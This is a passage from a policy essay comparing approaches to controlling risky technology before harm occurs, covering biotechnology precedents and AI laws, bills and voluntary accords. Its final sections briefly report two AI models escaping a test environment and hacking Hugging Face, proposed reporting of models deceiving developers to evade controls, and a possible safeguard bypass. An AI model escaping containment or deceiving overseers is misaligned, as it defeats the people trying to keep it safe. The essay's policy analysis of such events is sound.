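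He describes one way to do this. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed a weekly approval. The same signatures would authorize every machine, so the three bodies could not stop one country's computers and exempt another's.

This answers the objection about time, but it lets each of the three bodies shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. That is a great deal of central power for a philosophy based on distrust of it. Buterin limits that power by leaving out consumer devices and by making exemptions technically impossible. The chips would also have to be in the machines before the emergency, so he accepts control in advance over hardware, though not over individual models. He regards this control only as a way to buy time,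 because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, share Buterin's distrust of concentrated power but doubt that AI is an exceptional technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should centre policy on resilience. Like Wildavsky, they use the word to mean the ability to cope with unexpected harm. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades, since organisations need time to build products around a new capability and change how they work.

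The forecast is about adoption, so rapid progress in the models does not refute it. But it offers little reassurance about misuse, because a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital before the hospital has reorganised its departments to use it. The two authors acknowledge this limit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

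Their argument about misuse is that defences work best outside the model. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has too little information about the sender's plans to distinguish them. If the developer trains it to refuse, honest users lose a useful tool, and the fraudster can still split the job into innocent-looking pieces. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people from fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Similarly, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA whether or not the customer used AI.

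Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who may build or obtain powerful AI. Such policies work fairly well for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to license models, restrict downloadable ones and perhaps control who may use the rest over the internet. These measures would leave powerful AI in fewer hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more dangerous than an AI system escaping control. They acknowledge that someone who fears superintelligence has reason to prefer the opposite policy, and they doubt that a compromise would work.

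They point out that software tools have for years been better than people at finding flaws. Some of these tools, called fuzzers, bombard a program with unusual inputs until it crashes. Although anyone could download them, they came to be used mainly for defense, because a program's owner can test it more thoroughly than an outsider can. On this view, the company should make its new model widely available fairly soon. Governments should pay for schools, hospitals and power grids to test their systems with AI, and reward security experts who report flaws. They would not object to a short delay, and they accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare and that restricting access might help in the short run.

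The comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring than it seems, because when a fuzzer makes a program crash, an expert usually still has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash and then write the exploit. A model that does all of this removes the need for that scarce skill. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their wider reasoning, arguing that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may still be unlike earlier ones. But it finds that their policies may be right for a different reason, because slowing down defenders while attackers advance is especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

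Their main reply is that restriction cannot replace resilience. If a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, a country that had relied on keeping them scarce would suddenly be defenceless. This is a convincing argument for building defences but a weaker one against restriction, because a delay of a few months may be enough to repair the most important software. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient work they recommend, which requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money. Restricting a few companies is tempting partly because the president can do it alone.

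Their case against restriction also does not apply to many other laws. According to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, it does not extend to rules about present harms such as deepfakes.

### Preparing to regulate

The fourth position is older than the debate over AI. The political scientist David Guston used the term *anticipatory governance* for a society's capacity to manage new technologies while this is still possible. He wanted to build this capacity by exploring several possible futures, involving the public early, and having social scientists work alongside researchers in the laboratory. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a similar framework for *responsible innovation*, under which researchers should anticipate the effects of their work, question their own assumptions, include other people in their decisions, and be willing to change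 course.

Much of this work grew out of public opposition to genetically modified crops and worries about nanotechnology. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) calls the usual management of risk a "back-end response", because officials try to limit harm from an innovation without influencing its direction. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) traces responsible innovation to dissatisfaction with a system in which the market determines what succeeds and governance often comes only after risks have emerged.

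Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe how this worked in a British project on cooling the climate. The researchers wanted to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, as a first test of equipment that might one day spray reflective particles. The test was harmless, but an outside panel asked them to do more work on possible future uses and public opinion before running it. They later cancelled the test, partly because of concerns about a patent application.

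The developer of a flaw-finding model could use a similar process before training it. It would consult software maintainers and hospital technicians, and decide in advance which results would make it stop. A book from the Mercatus Center argues that responsible and permissionless innovation are compatible. That is true if the process only produces advice, but not if a panel can stop the project, because the developer then needs the panel's permission.

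Winter and Bullock agree that governments should prepare, but they object that officials are very bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They propose *radical optionality*, under which a government avoids heavy regulation for now but acquires the staff, information and legal tools to regulate well later. Like the economists' advice, this keeps a choice open, but it lets AI development continue in the meantime.

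Their argument has four assumptions:

1. AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. It takes years to build the institutions for that oversight.

The word "radical" refers mainly to how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of helping would still be worth its cost. This doesn't follow for every measure, since the same money and experts might achieve more elsewhere. But many of their proposals are cheap. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They also want protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft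 of AI models, government testing and higher pay for technical staff.

They prefer flexible rules because fixed ones become outdated quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than the legislature.

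Under this approach, the government would learn about the flaw-finding model from the company's reports, its own tests or a worried employee. It could warn hospitals and help the company protect the model from spies. Its power to order a delay is less clear. Winter and Bullock note that in April 2026 a company could probably have released a model like Mythos without warning and without breaking any law. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish its opponents.

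The most serious objection is probably that a well-informed government may still be unable to act in time. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Their best answer is a conditional rule, which a legislature passes now but which takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability. That would work for hacking, but it requires lawmakers to predict what the danger will look like, and Winter and Bullock distrust such predictions.

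Critics from the other side worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that the power to collect information or run tests is hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agency. This reply works for the measures they list, but it becomes weaker with every conditional rule that lets officials block a release.

### How much warning each position needs

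All four positions depend on warning time, the period between the first usable evidence of a danger and the point when serious harm becomes unavoidable. The fourth position has two rows in the table because anticipatory governance and radical optionality need different kinds of warning.

| Position | What it must assume about warning time |
|---|---|
| **Differential technological development** | People can identify the danger years ahead, while they can still change the order of research |
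| **Defensive acceleration** | There are years to build and spread defences, or the means to pause AI are already in place |
| **Resilience** | Harm arrives in amounts that people can survive, and they can repair the damage faster than it spreads |
| **Anticipatory governance** | The danger is foreseeable during research, before anyone has much to lose by stopping |
| **Radical optionality** | There are years to build institutions, and then enough time between a clear warning and the harm for lawmakers to act |

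Resilience requires the least knowledge of the danger in advance, since better backups help against many kinds of attack, but it still takes time. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months. If they get the flaw-finding model three months before attackers do, about 35 per cent of the computers will still be vulnerable when the attacks begin. A six-month head start would reduce this to 12.5 per cent. Defenders who worked twice as fast would reach that level in three months. Delay and investment in resilience therefore work well together, and the speed of repair matters even more if restriction can delay attackers by only a few months.

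The example favours all four positions, because programmers can fix most software flaws once they know about them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries about what he calls "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that hardly any defence could stop. His most plausible example is a self-replicating machine or organism that is easy to make and very hard to contain. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises a similar fear. People would have to avoid the research that leads to such a recipe, probably before anyone could prove it existed, because more time to build defences would not help.

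## Control in advance in biotechnology

Several times since 1974, biologists have avoided a line of research before anyone had proved it dangerous. Governments already required approval before companies could sell new medicines, but the attempt to control experiments, and later crops and embryos, before any harm had appeared was new. Some of these restraints held without a law to enforce them, while others broke down or stayed in place after the evidence no longer supported them.

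### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference in 1973 wrote to the US National Academies asking for a study of the possible danger, though they admitted that nobody had yet established any. The next year Paul Berg of Stanford, whose own laboratory had done some of the early experiments, led a group that asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiments. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Berg later recalled that the group had no evidence of a health risk, but also "no data absolving the planned experiments of any risk". Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, considers this a textbook use of the precautionary principle.

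The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded rules, under which riskier experiments needed stricter containment. They still deferred a few kinds of experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers at institutions that took NIH money, though most companies followed them too.

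NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as experiments kept showing no harm. By the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work or left it to local committees, and in 1982 human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale. The original fear was mostly unfounded, but acting on it did little damage, because the scientists had set a date for reconsidering the moratorium and NIH kept revising the rules that followed. Thierer's complaint that governments seldom revisit old rules does not apply here.

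The guidelines are still in force, but NIH now wants to replace them. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that would cover all biohazards, not only modified DNA, and reduce the requirements for low-risk research. It would also apply to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money.

Critics of Asilomar object mainly to who was there and what they discussed. Sundaram notes that only a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist attended, and asks whether the scientists were trying to avoid stricter regulation from outside. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in the following years and passed none. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the scientists had defined the issue as a technical problem that needed "a technical fix".

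Leaving warfare off the agenda looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Containment rules do not stop a government that wants to do harm. But the narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in three days, since the participants could estimate how likely a microbe was to escape but had no special authority on whether people should alter human genes.

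Non-scientists soon had a say anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for several months and appointed a panel of residents to study it. The panel recommended allowing it to continue with a few extra safeguards, which suggests that involving the public need not have led to a ban.

### Genetically modified crops

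Under a 1986 framework, US agencies were to judge a modified crop by its traits, as they would any other crop. A 1990 European Union law instead required authorisation for any organism altered with certain techniques, whatever its traits. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because the US Department of Agriculture long chose which crops to review partly by technique, asking whether the developer had used DNA from a plant pest.

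Even so, the results were very different. More than 90 per cent of American maize, soybeans and cotton is now genetically modified. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

In 2010 the European Commission summarised 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years, and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about human health in 2016. They also found that weedkiller-resistant weeds had become a major problem where farmers relied heavily on weedkiller-tolerant crops. But that harm comes from the trait and how farmers use it, and a conventionally bred crop with the same trait could cause it too. This is evidence for judging the product rather than the method used to breed it. Taleb and colleagues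 would answer that a record of safe use is weak evidence against a rare disaster, but the EU's rules never depended on that argument.

The best-known dispute over the harm done by caution is about Golden Rice, which Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues first described in 2000. It contains beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used the option value of waiting to infer how large the costs of approving the rice must have seemed to India's government for it to hold back a crop with known health benefits. They calculated that these perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year, and that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade of delay.

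The estimate assumes that the rice was ready for farmers soon after 2000. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016, pointing out that plant breeders were still struggling to produce a version that yielded as much as ordinary rice. The first version also contained little beta carotene, and one with much more did not appear until 2005. If breeding problems explain part of the delay, then part of the $199 million reflects those problems rather than the power of the opposition.

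The health benefit is also uncertain. Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated in 2006 that Golden Rice could remove between 9 and 59 per cent of the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India, depending mainly on how many people ate it and how well it worked. Other remedies exist too. In the Philippines, the share of young children with the deficiency fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008 without Golden Rice.

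The delay to Golden Rice may still have done harm. Campaigners and strict rules made the research slower and more expensive, and even the low estimates suggest that many children would have benefited from the rice. The cause of the later delay is easier to identify. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 because it was not satisfied that the rice was safe.

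The EU has moved towards the American approach for newer methods such as gene editing. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the old law, even if the change could have occurred naturally. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to exempt most plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding. Seed companies would have to label the seeds, but shops would not have to label the food. Plants with larger changes or bred to tolerate weedkiller would still need authorisation. The EU took more than 30 years to loosen its rules, whereas NIH began to relax its guidelines after two.

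### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some biologists alter viruses or bacteria to learn how they might evolve. This is usually called gain-of-function research, but the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Most such changes are harmless, so regulators have had to define the dangerous ones, and they have tried several times.

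The dispute began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out details of the two studies, then reversed its advice, and both appeared in 2012. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers had agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, and the US government published new rules a month after it ended, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

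In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza or two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. It allowed some projects to continue after further review. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals one at a time. Klotz and Koblentz found the principles of this review reasonable but thought the process could be stronger. Officials sent only a handful of projects through the review.

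The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, which remains unsettled. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, which Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) linked to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

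Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to replace it and, in the meantime, to suspend research that might be dangerous. NIH then withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) suggested that Congress look into what universities were now supposed to do.

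The replacement took more than a year. The United States Government (2026) issued it in July, and it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The policy defines this as research on a biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The results include making the agent spread more easily and reviving an extinct one. Research that might meet this definition must go to an independent review body, which is supposed to answer within 90 days. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

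In terms of Manson's three parts, the policy's remedy is severe but the conditions for applying it are loose. Scientists must halt an experiment if experts would expect a dangerous result with "a non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. The policy covers all pathogens, while earlier policies focused on listed agents or possible causes of a pandemic. The deadlines are also unclear, since agencies have 180 days to write their guidance according to one passage and 120 according to another.

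Lipsitch was less impressed this time, saying that in practice the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

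The suspension has already affected work that seems unlikely to start a pandemic. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that flagged projects would stay paused until the new guidance and the review body were in place. By then, the temporary pause had lasted over a year for these researchers.

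The policy applies to private research only indirectly. A university that accepts federal money for the life sciences must check all its work in the field, including work that a company or foundation pays for, and report anything that might be dangerous. An institution that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow the policy and warned that not doing so may affect its chances of getting such money later. The policy also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. The government admits that stopping all of this research in the United States would require a new law.

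### Heritable genome editing

An edit to an embryo can pass to the child's descendants, who cannot consent to it. At a summit in Washington in 2015, the organisers said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later.

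He had broken Chinese guidelines, but these carried no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would do this, through a clause it must renew every year.

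The announcement strengthened the norm that He Jiankui had violated. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists and ethicists called for a fixed-term moratorium, and in 2023 the organisers of another summit said that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. No further births from edited embryos had become public by late 2025. But secrecy had been easy in He's case, because several foreign scientists knew of his plans and none of them made the plans public.

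Private funding is becoming a problem too. In 2025 American start-ups began raising private money to study how to edit embryos safely, and the Wall Street Journal reported that one had looked for countries that would allow the work. Public funders have no influence over such companies, so restraint depends on national laws and on whether any country decides to attract the business.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

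Most laboratories buy DNA from specialised suppliers, who can check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is. This screening controls a material rather than an experiment, much as governments control uranium. It interferes little with ordinary research, since nearly every order is harmless.

The American government recommended nucleic acid screening in 2010 but did not require it. Industry standards and revised guidance followed, and the Biden administration later made screening a condition of federal research funding (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). A framework issued in April 2024 set out the details. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether they had done so.

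According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a US policy released on 5 November 2026 will require anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders above a short minimum length with software that a federal standards agency has tested, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The machines must not run any job that the software has not cleared. Independent testing is an improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

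It does not cover private buyers, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Anyone who wants to avoid the checks needs only one such supplier. Many of the largest companies already screen voluntarily, and GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asked Congress to require it of everyone. Companies that screen would benefit, because their competitors would have to pay for it too.

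Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in January, and the House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on similar measures. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that an American law could spread screening further than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States.

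### Why some restraints held

Voluntary restraint worked best when few people could do the work, most of them agreed they should wait, and the same few public agencies funded them.

| Case | Few able to do it? | Shared norm? | Control over funding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–75** | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly public | No known breach |
| **Bird flu research, 2012** | Yes | Yes, for a year | Yes, mostly public | The halt held, but scientists still disagreed afterwards |
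| **Modified crops** | A few large companies at first | No | No, mostly private | Restriction held only where governments imposed it |
| **Heritable genome editing** | No | Yes | Less and less | One known breach |
| **Synthetic DNA** | Fairly few suppliers | Among the largest ones | Only over buyers with public money | Many suppliers screen, but not all |

The number of people matters because, as Sandberg said, a ban can fail if just one laboratory goes ahead. If each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a moratorium in a given year, the chance that all comply is about 90 per cent with 10 laboratories and 5 per cent with 300.

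Norms and funding both work by making each breach less likely. If each laboratory's annual chance of a breach falls to 0.1 per cent, the probability that all 300 will comply for a year is about 74 per cent. Sundaram argues that people who discuss dangerous science think too much about strict regulation and too little about how scientists train, what their colleagues expect of them and who pays them. The 1974 moratorium supports this, though it was also easy to accept because it was short and the people who had to stop work had proposed it.

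Control in advance is also easier when the boundary is clear. It is easy to tell whether a doctor has started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but experts disagree about which pathogen experiments are dangerous, and the American definition has changed with almost every new policy. Funding conditions can also change with the government. They made it easy to stop research in 2014 and 2025, but they also made it easy to discard the 2024 policy before anyone had tried it.

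Five cases are too few to tell these causes apart. Large profits may explain the spread of modified crops better than the lack of a norm does, since companies had little to gain from most of the research that scientists agreed to postpone.

### Mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins are left-handed and DNA is right-handed. Chemists can already make mirror images of some of these molecules, and a mirror organism would consist entirely of them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the natural defences of people, animals and plants and spread irreversibly. They asked that nobody try to create such bacteria, and that funders not fund the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

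The mirror organisms that the signatories of the warning wanted to prevent were still perhaps 10 to 30 years off, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). BBC Science Focus reports that the EU, the United States and China had all funded work towards them, some of it as recently as 2019. Some of the signatories had worked on the idea before giving it up, and *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that they knew of no one still pursuing it.

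Mirror life is the clearest case in biology for control before a technology exists. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that people cannot wait to manage the harm after it occurs, because once someone has made a viable organism, the knowledge of how to make another could spread quickly. The evidence comes from theory and from experiments with separate molecules, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without creating one. Collingridge's problem of ignorance therefore remains, but his problem of entrenchment has not begun, because no company sells mirror organisms and no patients depend on them.

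Giving up mirror cells also means losing little. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. In a brief published by United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of the molecules as low and those of a self-replicating mirror organism as extraordinarily high.

Institutions have responded mostly with meetings. The Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies held meetings in 2025, and GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a debate at the World Health Organization. ORF Middle East compares these efforts to Asilomar. However, many of them have a common origin in the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the scientists behind the warning work. The fund asked for the National Academies workshop, took part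 in the Paris meeting and helped pay for the meeting that Gillum and Daemmrich discuss in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. The number of meetings is therefore weak evidence that many groups have independently reached the same view, though a norm can spread from a single source.

The most concrete step so far is the July 2026 US policy on pathogens, in which a six-word footnote bans federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. No government has yet passed a law against creating them with private money.

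Scientists disagree more about where research leading toward mirror life should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to an article in *Nature* by Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, on whether research like his should end. He thinks mirror organisms are too remote to justify broad restrictions on useful work. At the end of 2025, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of research might unintentionally make mirror life easier to create. Funders who restrict only the last step may find that earlier research has made it easy, but restricting every step would stop a good deal of harmless chemistry.

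Mirror life now meets all three conditions that helped in 1974, but the restraint would have to last for decades instead of months. If ten laboratories each had a 1 per cent chance of breaking it in any given year, the chance that all ten would comply for 30 years would be only about 5 per cent. The number of laboratories able to create mirror life will probably also grow as the methods improve.

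## Laws and proposals that act before an AI model is released

Nobody has made a mirror organism yet, so biologists can ask for restraint before there is anything to sell. But lawmakers who want to control AI in advance have to write rules for companies that already earn billions from AI and keep releasing more capable models. In early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. China comes closer because it has required companies since 2023 to file a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, mainly to control political content.

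### Laws in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It can release the model without waiting for a response. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, but only after officials find a problem. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

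The Act is stricter about risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. Before selling a system for these uses, the developer must show that it meets standards for data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses the developer does the checking itself, but an outside body usually has to certify AI in products such as medical devices. These duties, the part of the Act that most resembles prior approval, were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

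In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything except training and testing. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which covers models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train and puts most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The law lets companies choose their own tests and gives no official the power to stop a release.

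*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, explains the law as a response to the Collingridge dilemma. The state wants evidence before it writes stricter rules. It trusts companies to design their own precautions and then checks their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs better evaluators, fuller incident reports and a way to deal with recursive self-improvement. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

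### Voluntary arrangements

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The test doesn't deal with biological weapons or loss of control, and the order says that this part authorises no mandatory licence. Several developers had already agreed in May to give a federal testing centre early access to their models, according to the consultancy EY.

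Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the testing framework in August but had not published it. In October, Conner still found it unclear which models the framework covered and whether a company could share a covered model with a foreign government.

The government had meanwhile shown that it could stop a model without an AI law. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, Amazon had warned officials that its researchers might have found a way round the safeguards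 in Fable, a public version of Mythos. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, and four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Secretary for information about the risks. The halt was quick, but as Ball complained at the time, nobody knew what a company had to show to satisfy the government.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

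- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An outside auditor can tell the board that a control has failed, but only the company can decide to stop.

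Companies sometimes hold back their own models. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These decisions cost the companies money, so they are evidence that testing can change what a company does. But a company can reverse such a decision whenever a rival pulls ahead.

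### Bills and recommendations

The framework Anthropic published with Amodei's June essay would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An independent evaluator would review each company's tests and publish the findings. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the automation of AI research. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations.

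The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October is narrower. As The News International describes it, a company would choose and pay an evaluator from a government register, but the fee couldn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model's release or its use inside the company. No other agency could suspend it. The threat would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), it would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. This list leaves out automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework.

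The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. A model that could help someone build a deadly virus threatens nobody until such a person gets hold of it, so a judge who read the word strictly might have to allow the release. The government would also bear the burden of proof. This protects well against the political abuse that Thierer and Londono fear, but it makes the bill much weaker than a system that requires developers to show their models are safe.

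Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, points out that a company would have to report some incidents within 72 hours even if they did no harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The essay objects that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. The bill also addresses Stout's worry that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them, since Congress's watchdog would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

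Another House bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems. Lieu's office said the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and fines could reach $20 million a day. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, have drafted a bill that Semafor considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not public in September, but Cruz said it would address biological and nuclear threats.

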